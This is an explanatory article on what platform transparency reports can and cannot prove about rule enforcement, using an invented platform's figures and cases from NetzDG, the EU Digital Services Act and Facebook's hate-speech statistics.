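# Do Platform Transparency Reports Show That Rules Are Enforced?

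## What do transparency reports contain, and what would count as proof of enforcement?

A transparency report is a document that an online company publishes regularly, with figures on how it applied its own rules, or the law, to what users posted. A typical report gives the number of posts, videos or accounts the company removed, sorted by the rule they broke, and the share it found before any user complained. Many reports also cover appeals, and some estimate how often users see forbidden material. Social networks and video sites publish the best-known reports, but marketplaces, app stores, pornography sites and Wikipedia publish them too, and AI companies have begun to release similar figures on the accounts they ban.

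*How transparent are transparency reports?* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2023) traces the genre to Google in 2010 and Twitter in 2012, whose reports covered governments' takedown demands. Reports on how companies enforce their own rules came later. They raise a harder problem, because readers can mistake a large number of removals for proof that a company applies its rules. The meaning of that number depends heavily on the stage of the moderation process at which the company counts.

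### One post, from upload to appeal

*Content moderation in user-to-user online services* (2023), by the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes how content moderation usually proceeds. Ofcom based this account on two years of talks with six companies, including Facebook, YouTube and Reddit.

When a user uploads a post that threatens a local shopkeeper, software first compares it with databases of material known to break the rules and blocks any match. A newly written threat won't match anything, so other users can see it within seconds. A user may then report it, or it may be flagged by a classifier, a program trained on past human decisions to estimate how likely an item is to break a rule. If that estimate is high enough, the software may delete the post at once. Otherwise the post joins a queue for a human moderator and may stay visible while it waits. Meta orders its queue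 by how likely a violation is, how fast the post is spreading and how severe the harm would be. The moderator then removes the post or leaves it up, and may also suspend its author. The author can usually appeal, and a further review may restore the post.

Some services depart from this pattern. Reddit relies heavily on volunteer moderators, and Pornhub said in 2022 that its staff reviewed every upload before publication. But the pattern is common enough to show where the published figures come from.

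Prevalence, which is measured at the viewing stage, is the estimated share of all content views that went to rule-breaking content, whether or not anyone flagged it. The takedown count comes from the review stage and is the number of items or accounts acted on in a period. Meta calls its version "content actioned" and includes some measures short of removal. The proactive rate combines two stages and is the share of items acted on that the company found before a user reported them. Figures on appeals and restored posts come from the end of the process.

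A threat that no user reports and no classifier flags never reaches a moderator, so the takedown count, the proactive rate and the appeal figures all omit it, even though people see it. Only a sample drawn from all content on the service, flagged or not, could include it.

### An invented platform

Real companies disclose too little for an outsider to calculate all the usual figures together, so this example uses an invented company. In one reporting period, its users upload 10 million posts, of which 20,000 break a rule. The base rate, which is the share of posts that break a rule before any filtering, is therefore 0.2%. The company removes 1,000 posts, 970 found first by its software and 30 reported by users. Of these removals, 900 are correct and 100 are mistakes. Users view posts 1 billion times in total, including 500,000 views of violating posts.

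Every post then falls into one of four groups. The company rightly removed 900 posts and wrongly removed 100. It left up 19,100 posts that broke a rule and the remaining 9,979,900, which did not. The standard figures can be calculated from these counts by division.

| Figure | What it measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takedown count | Posts acted on | 900 + 100 | 1,000 |
| Proactive rate | Of posts acted on, the share the company found first | 970 ÷ 1,000 | 97% |
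| Precision | Of posts acted on, the share that really broke a rule | 900 ÷ 1,000 | 90% |
| Recall | Of all rule-breaking posts, the share the company caught | 900 ÷ 20,000 | 4.5% |
| Accuracy | Of all decisions, including decisions to leave a post up, the share that were right | (900 + 9,979,900) ÷ 10,000,000 | 99.8% |
| Prevalence | Of all views, the share that went to rule-breaking posts | 500,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 | 0.05% |

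All six figures are true at once. The company can accurately report that it finds 97% of the posts it removes before anyone complains, that 99.8% of its decisions are right, and that only one view in 2,000 is of a violating post. A critic can just as accurately report that more than 95% of violating posts stayed up.

The 97% proactive rate and the 4.5% recall differ because they have different denominators. The proactive rate is a share of the posts the company removed, while recall is a share of the posts it should have removed. Accuracy is high because nearly all posts are harmless, and leaving a harmless post up counts as a correct decision. If the company removed nothing, it would still be right about 9,980,000 of 10 million posts, which is also 99.8%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) make this objection to the EU's requirement that platforms report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation.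 Literal accuracy is a poor measure when one class of item vastly outnumbers the other, and the law does not specify what data a company should measure it on.

Prevalence (0.05%) is lower than the base rate (0.2%) because violating posts on this platform average 25 views each, compared with 100 for posts in general. Moderators may be removing or demoting popular violating posts early, but it could equally be that few people are interested in viewing them.

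The flattering figures are realistic. According to Ofcom, YouTube reported for the first quarter of 2023 that automated flagging first detected 93.7% of the videos the platform removed, and that violating content received 0.08–0.10% of views.

### Three questions to ask of a figure

A reader can doubt a number in a transparency report for three reasons. The number may be wrong, it may be right but not measure enforcement, or it may measure enforcement accurately but be useless for comparison with last year or with another company. Arguments about transparency reports often confuse these doubts, though each calls for a different check.

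The invented company's figures are correct if it really removed 1,000 posts and software really found 970 of them first. For most of the history of transparency reports, outsiders could not check such figures. Zornetta (2026) writes that critics have long regarded the reports as closer to public relations than to accountability, and treats mandatory audits as one of the EU's most significant responses to disclosures that nobody could verify. However, an audit that checked only whether the figures were correct would approve the invented company's 97%.

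Davy, a former trust-and-safety data scientist, distinguishes operational metrics from evaluation metrics in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. Operational metrics count what a system did, such as posts blocked or appeals received. Evaluation metrics, such as precision, recall and prevalence, add a human judgement about whether the system was right. Davy gives an example from late 2024, when Meta's actions against adult nudity and sexual activity roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. That count alone doesn't show whether users posted more of it, Meta got better at catching it, or Meta started blocking innocent posts. The number of appeals stayed level while the number of successful appeals more than doubled, which points to at least some wrongful blocking. Nobody outside Meta can work out how much, because many people whose posts disappear never appeal.

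Direct evidence of enforcement would start from violations rather than removals. Someone would draw a random sample of everything users posted, have people who know the written rules judge each post, and then check what the company did about those that broke a rule. On the invented platform, this would give the 4.5%. It would also take a lot of work, because with a base rate of 0.2%, reviewers would have to read about 100,000 posts to find 200 violations, of which the company would have removed about nine. Measuring prevalence has the same drawback. *Metrics for Content Moderation*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), calls it a "premium metric" because careful review of a random sample is expensive and leads to few removals.

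High recall alone would not prove enforcement. A company that deleted all 10 million posts would reach 100% recall, with a precision of 0.2%. Companies can usually adjust a classifier to miss fewer violations, but it will then wrongly remove more posts, and vice versa, so a recall figure means little without the precision figure. Recall also doesn't measure speed, since a threat removed after a million views counts the same as one removed after ten. Ofcom points out that companies generally design moderation to limit views of violating content, without guaranteeing that none gets through. Proof of enforcement therefore shouldn't require perfection. It should show, for example, that a company caught most violations before many people viewed them, without removing a large number of innocent posts.

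In 2019, independent experts commissioned by Facebook called on the company to publish precision and recall. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although Davy notes that it already used them internally. More than six years later, it had still not published them.

Transparency figures are hard to compare over time and between companies. Facebook removed 31.8 million pieces of content under its adult nudity and sexual activity rules in the first quarter of 2021, 13% more than in the previous quarter. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that the problem grew, because Facebook noted that it had adjusted its matching software and could now act on old posts. TSPA uses this example to warn against reading numbers without context. Companies may also count in different units. If an authority sends one order listing ten items and another listing one, a company may report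 two demands or eleven. Even the same term can refer to different measures. TSPA describes prevalence as normally based on a random sample of content, while Facebook's published figure is a share of views. On the invented platform, one of these measures is near 0.2% and the other is 0.05%.

### The Santa Clara Principles

In 2018, before legislators took much interest, human rights organisations, advocates and academics tried to settle what a good report should contain by drawing up the Santa Clara Principles. A wider coalition expanded the principles in 2020 and 2021, and twelve major companies have endorsed them, including Apple, Meta, Google and Reddit. The "Numbers" section of the expanded version calls on companies to publish how many posts and accounts they acted on, how many users appealed and with what result, how many posts they restored without an appeal, and how many demands they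 received from governments, with breakdowns by country and by rule.

Urman and Makhortykh scored 13 reports from ten large companies against that list, using the latest reports available in November 2021 and adding later ones up to August 2022. None complied in full. Only Snapchat gave the total of posts and accounts acted on with both breakdowns. No report gave complete figures on appeals, and none included the number of user reports that came from bots. Apple and Amazon published nothing about removals under their own rules. Companies scored much better on reporting government demands than on reporting their own decisions. Urman and Makhortykh connect this pattern with the fact that many of the reports began after the Snowden leaks on state surveillance.

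Those scores describe a period when publication was largely voluntary, and they measure only disclosure. The Principles mainly address the concern that companies remove too much and treat speakers unfairly, and the list under "Numbers" reflects this. It includes neither prevalence nor, by name, recall; the nearest item is the "confidence/accuracy/success rates" of automated processes. The invented company could publish every count on the list, broken down by country, without revealing that 19,100 violating posts were still up.

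### What the law requires

Germany was early to make transparency reports compulsory. Its Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, gave services 24 hours after a complaint to remove obviously illegal content and, with some exceptions, seven days to remove other illegal content. It also required them to publish reports on how they handled complaints, so the reports did not cover content that nobody had complained about.

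The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 goes much further. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, providers have had to report on moderation at least once a year since February 2024, though most small firms are exempt. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months. They must also assess the risks their services create, undergo an independent audit every year and publish the results. Researchers can apply for access to data, including internal data if a national regulator has vetted them.

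Besides the periodic reports, there is a public record of individual decisions, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. Each time an online platform removes or restricts something, it must give the affected user a statement of reasons and send a copy to the database. Over six months of 2026, 367 platforms submitted 3.8 billion statements and described 43% of the decisions as fully automated. The database covers only action taken, so it has no record of posts that platforms overlooked.

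At first each company interpreted the reporting duties in its own way, as HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, found when it examined the early reports. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template, and the first harmonised reports, covering the second half of 2025 for the very large platforms, came out in early 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) announced that anyone could now easily compare the volume of moderation decisions across platforms. If the companies filled in the template reliably, readers can compare volume, but they can't necessarily compare enforcement, because the same column can hold counts made under different rules. X, for example, permits consensual adult nudity, which other services forbid.

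Davy argues, more fundamentally, that the DSA requires the wrong numbers. Its list closely resembles one in the Commission's 2020 consultation, which asked companies what they already published voluntarily. He adds that the template did not change how the metrics are defined, but this gives the template too little credit. The European Commission's instructions require accuracy, precision and recall for automated removals, and also a measure of exposure, such as the share of views that went to illegal or forbidden content. These requirements are limited in scope, though, because precision and recall are reported for each automated tool separately, and each company chooses its own test data and method as long as it describes them. A classifier might catch 80% of the violations in a test set its owner assembled, while the platform as a whole catches 4.5% of the violations its users post.

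Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom sends each of the most widely used services a notice stating what the service must publish. Ofcom's *Transparency*, a call for views that closed in April 2026, asked the public what those notices should require. Ofcom published the register of these services on 10 July 2026 (Littlewood and Miah, 2026, *Ofcom publishes Register of Categorised Services*), and the law firm Mishcon de Reya expects the first reports by summer 2027. Australia's Online Safety Act 2021 similarly lets the eSafety Commissioner, the national regulator, order services to report on how they meet a set of basic safety expectations. Notices have a practical advantage over the DSA, which lists its metrics in the legislation itself, because a regulator that finds a figure uninformative can ask for a better one in the next notice.

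## What does a takedown count show?

Suppose the invented company's next report lists 2,000 removals instead of 1,000. The company could present the increase as tougher enforcement, and a newspaper could present it as a sign that rule-breaking on the platform is getting out of control. The count is consistent with both explanations because it doesn't show how many posts the company should have removed.

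### Three ways to double a count

Each of the three changes below would double the count. The table assumes that nine in ten removals are still correct.

| What changed | Violating posts | Rightly removed | Wrongly removed | Violating posts left up | Recall | Takedown count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first period) | 20,000 | 900 | 100 | 19,100 | 4.5% | 1,000 |
| Users break the rules twice as often | 40,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 38,200 | 4.5% | 2,000 |
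| The company catches twice the share | 20,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 18,200 | 9% | 2,000 |
| The company broadens its rule | 40,000 | 1,800 | 200 | 38,200 | 4.5% | 2,000 |

In the broader-rule case, the company extends a ban on threats to cover insults, and users post 20,000 insults. Removals double, even though users behave exactly as they did before and the software is no better. If software still finds 97% of the removed posts first, the company reports in all three cases that it removed 2,000 posts, 97% of them before any user complained.

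A faulty classifier could also double the count to 2,000 by removing an extra 1,000 harmless posts, but precision would fall from 90% to 45%. The count would also double if a spammer posted 1,000 copies of one forbidden advert and matching software deleted them all, possibly after a single human decision. Recall would also be misleading in this case, since it would rise to about 9% (1,900 of 21,000) even though the company had become no better at catching threats.

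Wei and colleagues suggest separating some of these causes by dividing the takedown count by an estimate of all violations, which is the total number of posts multiplied by the share of posts that break a rule. On the invented platform, this gives an estimated recall of 1,000 ÷ (10 million × 0.2%), or 5%. The true recall is 4.5%, and the estimate is slightly high because the formula counts the 100 mistaken removals as correct ones. The error is larger with the kind of prevalence figure Facebook publishes, which is a share of views. On the invented platform that figure is 0.05%, and using it in place of 0.2% gives an estimated recall of 20%.

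### Old posts and wider scanning

A takedown count can rise for technical reasons. Facebook's count of nudity removals rose by 13%, or about 3.7 million, in early 2021 after a change to its matching software let it act on old posts. Takedown counts go by the date of removal, so some of those posts may have been on Facebook for years. Dividing the count by the quarter's uploads would therefore not give a true removal rate.

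TSPA compares the count with Facebook's prevalence figure for the same material, three or four views in every 10,000, to show that the service did not have a large and growing pornography problem. The prevalence figure suggests that few views went to nudity, but it can't show whether the problem was growing without earlier figures. Facebook's explanation, as TSPA quotes it, doesn't give the number of old posts, so readers can't tell whether those posts account for the whole 3.7 million.

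A second figure can sometimes help explain why a takedown count rose. Facebook acted on 9.6 million pieces of hate speech in the first quarter of 2020 and 22.5 million in the second, and attributed the rise to wider automated detection in English, Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian and Burmese. Its proactive rate, the share it found before users reported it, rose from 89% to 95% over the same period. Together, these figures imply that the number of items Facebook found first rose from about 8.5 million to 21.4 million, while the number users reported first stayed at about 1.1 million. That fits the company's explanation better than a sudden doubling of hate speech, which should have produced more user reports. The evidence is far from conclusive, because software that removes posts early also prevents users from reporting them, and neither figure shows how many of the extra removals were correct.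 Wider scanning can also raise counts of AI-related child abuse reports.

### Statements of reasons per user

Takedown counts may not be comparable across platforms even after dividing by the number of users. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many statements of reasons eight platforms sent to the EU's Transparency Database per monthly EU user in the second half of 2025. Pinterest sent about 2.0, TikTok 0.95, Facebook 0.70, Instagram 0.18, YouTube 0.11 and Snapchat 0.03, while X and LinkedIn each sent about 0.003. Pinterest's ratio was almost 600 times X's, which seems too large a gap to reflect strictness alone.

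X's position mostly results from what it chooses to file. It sends statements only about illegal content, although its transparency report lists 20.87 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service. Trujillo and colleagues read the DSA as requiring statements for those too. If X had filed them, its ratio would have been about 0.33 and it would have ranked above Instagram.

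Pinterest's figure is harder to explain. Its ratio was about 0.5 when it first sent data and has since increased fourfold, which Trujillo and colleagues find odd. They also found that Pinterest made its decisions a median of 372 days after an item was created, so much of the total must relate to earlier periods, as with Facebook's nudity count. Repetition may also contribute, because Pinterest users save one another's images as new "Pins", so one forbidden image can exist in many copies.

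User counts are also doubtful. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even if platforms reported takedowns and users perfectly, the ratio of takedowns to users would still depend on how much people post and what each service forbids.

### Germany's complaint forms

In Germany, the published figures depended heavily on where companies put the complaints form on their websites. The NetzDG law required large social networks to report how many complaints they received about content that broke certain criminal laws, and how many of those complaints led to removal or blocking. It also required an easily recognisable complaints procedure, but let each company design its own.

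The German federal government (Bundesregierung, 2020) found in its evaluation of the NetzDG that Twitter and YouTube had built the NetzDG complaint into their existing reporting menus, where users chose at a later step whether to complain under the law. Facebook, Instagram and Reddit had two separate routes. On services with separate routes, the ordinary flag usually sat next to the post, while users often had to go through the legal notice or the help pages to find the NetzDG form. Most companies then asked the user to name the criminal offence. YouTube grouped the offences under plainer headings.

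| | First half 2018 | Second half 2018 | First half 2019 | Second half 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: complaints | 1,704 | 1,048 | 1,050 | 4,274 |
| Facebook: complaints leading to action | 362 | 369 | 349 | 1,043 |
| Twitter: complaints | 264,818 | 256,462 | 503,464 | 843,527 |
| Twitter: complaints leading to action | 28,645 | 23,165 | 46,702 | 137,171 |
| YouTube: complaints | 214,827 | 250,957 | 304,425 | 277,478 |
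| YouTube: complaints leading to action | 58,297 | 54,644 | 71,168 | 71,907 |

In the first half of 2018, YouTube acted on about 160 times as many complaints as Facebook did. Their rates of action were similar, at 27% of complaints for YouTube and 21% for Facebook, so nearly all of the gap came from the number of complaints each company counted. Instagram and Reddit, which also had separate forms, never reported more than 500 complaints in a half-year.

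The totals also depended on the unit of counting. A user could list several posts in one submission, and Facebook counted submissions rather than posts, the unit used in the law. Facebook's *NetzDG* report (2019) gives 674 complaints for the first half of that year, while the government's table lists 1,050. For the second half of 2018, Facebook reported 500 complaints, according to IRIS Merlin, a European database of media law. The government's figure for the same submissions is 1,048.

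On 2 July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, fined Facebook €2 million over its report for the first half of 2018. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für die öffentliche Anhörung am 17. Juni 2020*, a statement to a parliamentary committee, the office's president explained that the report covered only a small part of the complaints Facebook had received, because the company counted only those submitted through a fairly hidden and awkward form (Friehe, 2020). The office also found fault with what Facebook disclosed about its moderators' organisation and training, and about how it informed the users involved.

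The legal dispute was over what counts as a complaint. Facebook treated a report as a NetzDG complaint, and applied the law's procedures to it, only if the user had filled in the NetzDG form. The office accepted that the law did not expressly forbid two reporting routes. But it held that, in case of doubt, any objection to a post that was in fact illegal under NetzDG was a NetzDG complaint, whichever route the user had taken. An exception would apply if a reasonable user could see that the ordinary flag would not lead to a check against the law, and could easily find a convenient form that would. In the office's view, Facebook did not meet this exception. Drabiniok (2019), in *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook*, adds that the office also relied on discrepancies with Facebook's separate report on its own rules.

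Facebook disputed the finding and said that the law lacked clarity. According to the Associated Press (2019), the company planned to appeal to get that clarity and then drop the appeal. The complaint had some basis, since the office considered nearly every part of the first reports inadequate, and not only Facebook's. Friehe wrote that several companies clearly improved their reports after the office opened proceedings. Facebook lodged an objection, and the fine was still not final in September 2020.

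Facebook's complaint count roughly quadrupled in the second half of 2019, but Twitter's was still almost 200 times as high, and the German government still considered Facebook's complaint form too hard to find and too complicated. If readers used complaint counts to judge how much illegal content a service carried, the companies that made complaining easy would have looked worst.

### "Numerators without denominators"

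The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hate, has made it a central complaint that transparency reports give counts without the totals needed to interpret them. ADL's *What’s Wrong with Transparency Reporting (and How to Fix It)* examined Twitter's figures for the second half of 2020. Twitter had acted against 142% more accounts for abuse and harassment than in the previous period, and 35% fewer for terrorism and violent extremism. ADL pointed out that Twitter's report did not give the total number of accounts, so readers could not tell whether the service had grown. Nor could they tell whether there were fewer terrorists on Twitter or Twitter was paying them less attention. ADL also objected to the word "actioned", because companies can use it for anything from deleting a post to labelling it.

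ADL's *Platform Transparency Reports*, a later audit of nine companies, repeated the criticism with an example from Facebook, which acted on 750,000 pieces of organised hate content in the third quarter of 2023. ADL wrote that without context, nobody could know whether that was a large number or a small fraction of such content. It called on companies to publish, among other things, the number of actions as a share of all content, as TikTok and Snapchat already did.

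That share would help less than ADL's criticism implies. It corrects for the growth of a service, so it would answer the question about Twitter's accounts. But on the invented platform it would rise from 0.01% to 0.02% in all three cases in the first table, without showing why. To judge whether 750,000 is a small fraction, readers would need the number of organised hate posts on Facebook, including those Facebook missed. ADL also asks for response times, successful appeals and the share of views that go to violating content, which is a better guide to what remains visible.

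Companies can fairly reply that a count shows the scale of moderation and the work involved, even if it leaves out other things. IRIS Merlin reports that in the second half of 2018, Twitter had just over 50 people to handle 256,462 complaints under Germany's NetzDG, and YouTube had 75 to handle 250,957. That is roughly 40 complaints per person per working day at Twitter and 27 at YouTube, which helps readers judge how carefully anyone could have read them.

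TSPA wants companies to put as much effort into explaining figures as into producing them. It also defends some differences in how companies count, because their products and policies may give them good reasons to differ. More detailed reports also take more work. A single edition can take several teams several months, and TSPA warns that this may leave small companies with fewer resources for making moderation more precise. This is a reasonable argument against demanding every possible breakdown from a small service, but it is much weaker for a company the size of Meta. Explanatory notes also can't replace a denominator that the company hasn't measured.

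### What a count can prove

A correct takedown count shows that the company acted at least that many times. Combined with a reliable precision figure, it also gives a minimum number of violations. The invented company made 1,000 removals at 90% precision, so users broke the rule at least 900 times. An outsider who suspected that the rule was never enforced would learn that it sometimes is.

A count of zero for a common offence would be more informative than a large number, but only if the company reports everything it does. The EU database contains no statements from X about actions it took on its own initiative, although it took nearly 21 million such actions in six months.

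Counts that list each kind of penalty separately can show how severely a company treats the violations it acts on. In the second half of 2020, according to ADL, Twitter suspended 464,804 accounts for child sexual exploitation and only removed content from 9,178. For hateful conduct, abuse and sensitive media together, it suspended 286,818 accounts and took milder measures against about 2.8 million. Twitter clearly punished the child sexual exploitation it found far more heavily, but the figures don't show what share of it Twitter found.

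## Does a high proactive detection rate mean that most violations are caught?

Many companies publish a proactive rate next to the takedown count, and it is often above 90%. Meta's *Proactive rate*, a web page explaining the metric, gives a formula that amounts to this:

Proactive rate = items the company found and acted on before any user reported them ÷ all items the company acted on

Neither the numerator nor the denominator of this fraction includes violations that nobody finds, so the invented company can have a 97% rate and only 4.5% recall. It left up 19,100 violating posts, but its rate would still be 97% if it had left up none or a million.

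Meta acknowledges on the same page that the rate doesn't reflect the violations it missed, how long detection took or how many people saw a post before it was detected. But Meta also calls the rate an indicator of how effectively it detects violations, which is true only if users report most of what the company misses.

### Why the rate depends on users

If users of the invented platform reported every violating post that its software missed, and the company removed them all, a 97% proactive rate would mean that the software had caught 97% of violations. If users reported only a few of the missed posts, the rate could still be 97% even if recall were very low. The table shows the recall of a company with a 97% proactive rate, ignoring mistaken removals.

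| Share of the software's misses removed after a user report | Recall |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 97% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 0.1% | 3% |

If *p* is the proactive rate and *r* is the share in the left-hand column, recall is *r* ÷ (1 − *p* + *pr*). On the invented platform, *r* is about 0.14%, which gives the 4.5% recall.

For hate speech, *r* may well be low because the people who see it may agree with it. An internal Facebook report from August 2020, described by Daily Maverick, found that serial hate-speech offenders in the United States often joined like-minded groups where people rarely reported rule-breaking. Reporting can also be difficult. In Afghanistan, even Facebook's instructions for reporting hate speech were mistranslated, according to a Financial Times article in the NZ Herald. CBS News reported one researcher's estimate that Facebook caught less than 1% of the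 hate speech posted there.

### Raising the rate without finding more

A company can raise its proactive detection rate by making it harder for users to report posts. If the invented company hid its report button, and removals prompted by user reports fell from 30 to 10, its rate would rise from 97% to 99% (970 ÷ 980) even though it removed 20 fewer posts.

Something similar seems to have happened at Facebook. In 2019, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation carried in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, the company cut the time its reviewers spent on users' hate-speech complaints and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. The Journal wrote that this made the software look more successful in Facebook's public statistics than it was, but the published account gives no figure for the effect. Facebook's proactive detection rate for hate speech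 was 24% when the company first published it, according to AdExchanger, and rose to 95% in the second quarter of 2020. Fewer complaints can't explain the whole rise, because the number of items that users reported before Facebook found them stayed level during the increase to 95%.

Removing easily detected material in bulk also raises the rate. Meta gives the example of a cyberattack in which spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If Meta detects the link before anyone reports it, the rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards, even though the detection technology hasn't changed. On the invented platform, deleting 9,000 copies of one forbidden advert would raise the rate to 99.7% (9,970 ÷ 10,000), but the same 19,100 violating posts would still be up.

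One of Meta's counting rules also raises its proactive detection rate. If a user reports a whole Facebook Page and a reviewer then finds a forbidden post on it, Meta counts that post as found proactively unless someone had reported the post itself.

Better enforcement can lower the proactive detection rate. Suppose the invented company made it easier for users to report posts and removed another 500 posts as a result, with the same precision. Its proactive detection rate would drop to 65% (970 ÷ 1,500), while its recall would rise from 4.5% to about 6.8%.

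Meta's monthly figures for India show that the rate can change sharply within two months. For bullying and harassment on Facebook, Meta (2022) reported a rate of 81.6% for July 2022 and 48.1% for September. The following year, Meta (2023) reported 70.8% for September and 93% for October. Multiplying each rate by the number of items acted on gives the last two columns below.

| Month | Items acted on | Proactive rate | Found first by Meta | Reported first by users |
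|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 306,200 | 81.6% | about 250,000 | about 56,000 |
| September 2022 | 237,800 | 48.1% | about 114,000 | about 123,000 |
| September 2023 | 425,700 | 70.8% | about 301,000 | about 124,000 |
| October 2023 | 374,300 | 93% | about 348,000 | about 26,000 |

Between September and October 2023, the proactive detection rate rose by 22 points, yet Meta acted on about 51,000 fewer items. Most of the rise came from a fall of about 98,000 in the number of removed items that users reported first (last column). If that number had stayed at its September level, the rate would have reached only about 74%. Meta may have removed some posts before anyone could report them, but it found only about 47,000 more items itself, so earlier removal would explain only part of the fall. The rest could reflect less bullying, fewer complaints or a backlog in reviewing them. The 2022 drop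 was different because the number of items Meta found itself fell by more than half.

### Facebook's 97% and Frances Haugen's 3–5%

The best-known argument over the proactive rate began in October 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, revealed that she had copied tens of thousands of internal documents. Her lawyers had filed at least eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The complaints alleged that Facebook had misled investors through misrepresentations and omissions, according to CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint*.

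According to a summary on Jim Hamilton's securities law blog (2021), Haugen alleged in one complaint that Facebook claimed to proactively remove over 90% of identified hate speech, when internal records showed that it removed as little as 3 to 5%.

Facebook had publicized the high figure in August 2021, when Rosen (2021), in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2021*, listed proactive rates of over 90% among the company's long-term trends. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, correctly defined the rate as a share of the content Facebook had acted on. Other people often misstated it. A Washington Post article, which ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A whistleblower's power*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told Congress in 2020 that Facebook removed 94% of the hate speech it found. That would be a different measure, since a company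 could remove all the hate speech it found even if it had found most of it through user reports.

The low figures are harder to interpret, because published accounts disagree about what Facebook's employees counted.

| Internal document | Wording of the document | The Journal's description |
|---|---|---|
| Note by a senior engineer, mid-2019 | Facebook takes action against about 2% of the hate speech on the platform | Automated systems removed posts that generated 2% of views of hate speech |
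| Note by a team of employees, March 2021 | Facebook "may action as little as 3-5% of hate" and 0.6% of violence and incitement | Automated systems removed posts that generated 3–5% of views of hate speech, and 0.6% of all content that broke the rules on violence and incitement |
| Another document cited in the complaint | Facebook deletes less than 5% of all the hate speech posted, an "optimistic estimate" | None |

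CBS News published the quotations from the first and third documents, and Shacknews' *Facebook only moderates 3-5% of hateful content* quotes the second. The March 2021 note seems to be about posts, and "action" could include measures short of removal. But the Journal, which reviewed the documents, describes the hate-speech figure as a share of views that covers only removals by automated systems. If the Journal is right, the estimate leaves out posts that human moderators removed after a complaint and posts that Facebook left up but showed to fewer people.

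None of the quoted passages gives a sample size or explains how the employees made their estimates. Measuring views could make a large difference, because a post that software deletes at upload has no views. It would add nothing to the 3–5% unless the employees also estimated how many views it would have had. In principle, Facebook could have deleted half of all hateful posts at upload and still scored 4% on such a measure.

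The third document makes that explanation unlikely, because it refers to hate speech posted rather than viewed and still puts the share below 5%. The documents may draw on the same data, so they may not be independent, but they all indicate that Facebook removed a small minority of hate speech. The 2019 engineer doubted that Facebook could remove more than 10–20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy.

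### Rosen's reply

Rosen gave Facebook's main response in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, arguing that removals were the wrong way to judge the company's work. Facebook deleted a post automatically only when its software rated the post very likely to be hate speech, because a lower threshold would also remove posts from people who were condemning hate speech or describing their own experience of it. When the rating was lower, Facebook could show the post to fewer people, stop recommending the group it came from or send it to a reviewer. Rosen therefore preferred prevalence, the share of views that went to hate speech, which had fallen by almost half in three quarters to about 0.05%.

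Rosen also conceded that the proactive rate, which had risen from 23.6% to over 97%, didn't show what Facebook was missing. The reply gave no alternative to the 3–5% estimate.

Rosen's argument is good if the aim is to reduce harm, since a hateful post does less damage when ten people see it than when 10,000 do. It is weaker as an answer to whether Facebook enforced its rules. Those rules prohibited hate speech, but the Journal reported that when Facebook only showed a post to fewer people, it did not punish the account that posted it. Someone could therefore break the rule repeatedly without penalty while prevalence fell.

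Both sides' figures can be true because each has a different denominator. The 97% is a share of what Facebook removed, the 3–5% is a share of all hate speech (or of its views), and the 0.05% is a share of all views on the service. The invented platform has almost the same three figures. If Facebook removed 3–5% of hateful posts, and users had reported 3% of the removed posts first, about one hateful post in a thousand came down after a user's report. That is strikingly few, but less surprising given that Facebook had cut the time it spent on such reports.

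The complaint therefore overstated its case by treating the two percentages as contradictory. Rochefort and Rogoff, of the research group Ranking Digital Rights, judged the statements "not technically contradictory", although they also saw them as typical of a long-standing strategy of obfuscation. The complaint's phrase "actually removed", as the blog reports it, is also firmer than the internal note, which estimated what Facebook "may action".

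The allegation of omission was stronger because Facebook had internal estimates of how much hate speech it missed, yet promoted a figure that did not measure this. Whether that broke securities law is a separate question. The SEC told CBS News that it does not comment on whether an investigation exists.

### What happened when Meta relied more on user reports

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, announced that it would wait for a user report before acting on many less severe violations, but would keep searching proactively for illegal and high-severity material. Other things being equal, the proactive rate for the less severe violations was bound to fall. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) confirmed a decrease across a range of policy areas, which Meta attributed partly to its efforts to make fewer mistakes. Social Media Today put the first-quarter drop for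 hateful conduct at 7%, and found that the rate for bullying and harassment had dropped by 20% by the third quarter.

Social Media Today took the later decline in the rate to mean that users were seeing more violating content. That might be true, but the decline can't show it, just as a high rate couldn't show that Facebook caught most hate speech. Meta estimated that bullying accounted for 0.07–0.08% of views on Facebook in the first quarter, up from 0.06–0.07%, and reported little change in most other areas.

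The underlying counts changed far more than the rate. In June 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, compared Meta's published figures for the six months before and after the change. According to Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, automatic removals fell from 35 million to 17.2 million, while user reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. If the second pair of figures refers to removals that followed a report, the proactive rate fell from about 92% to 83%. The rate alone would not show that Meta was removing little more than half as much as before.

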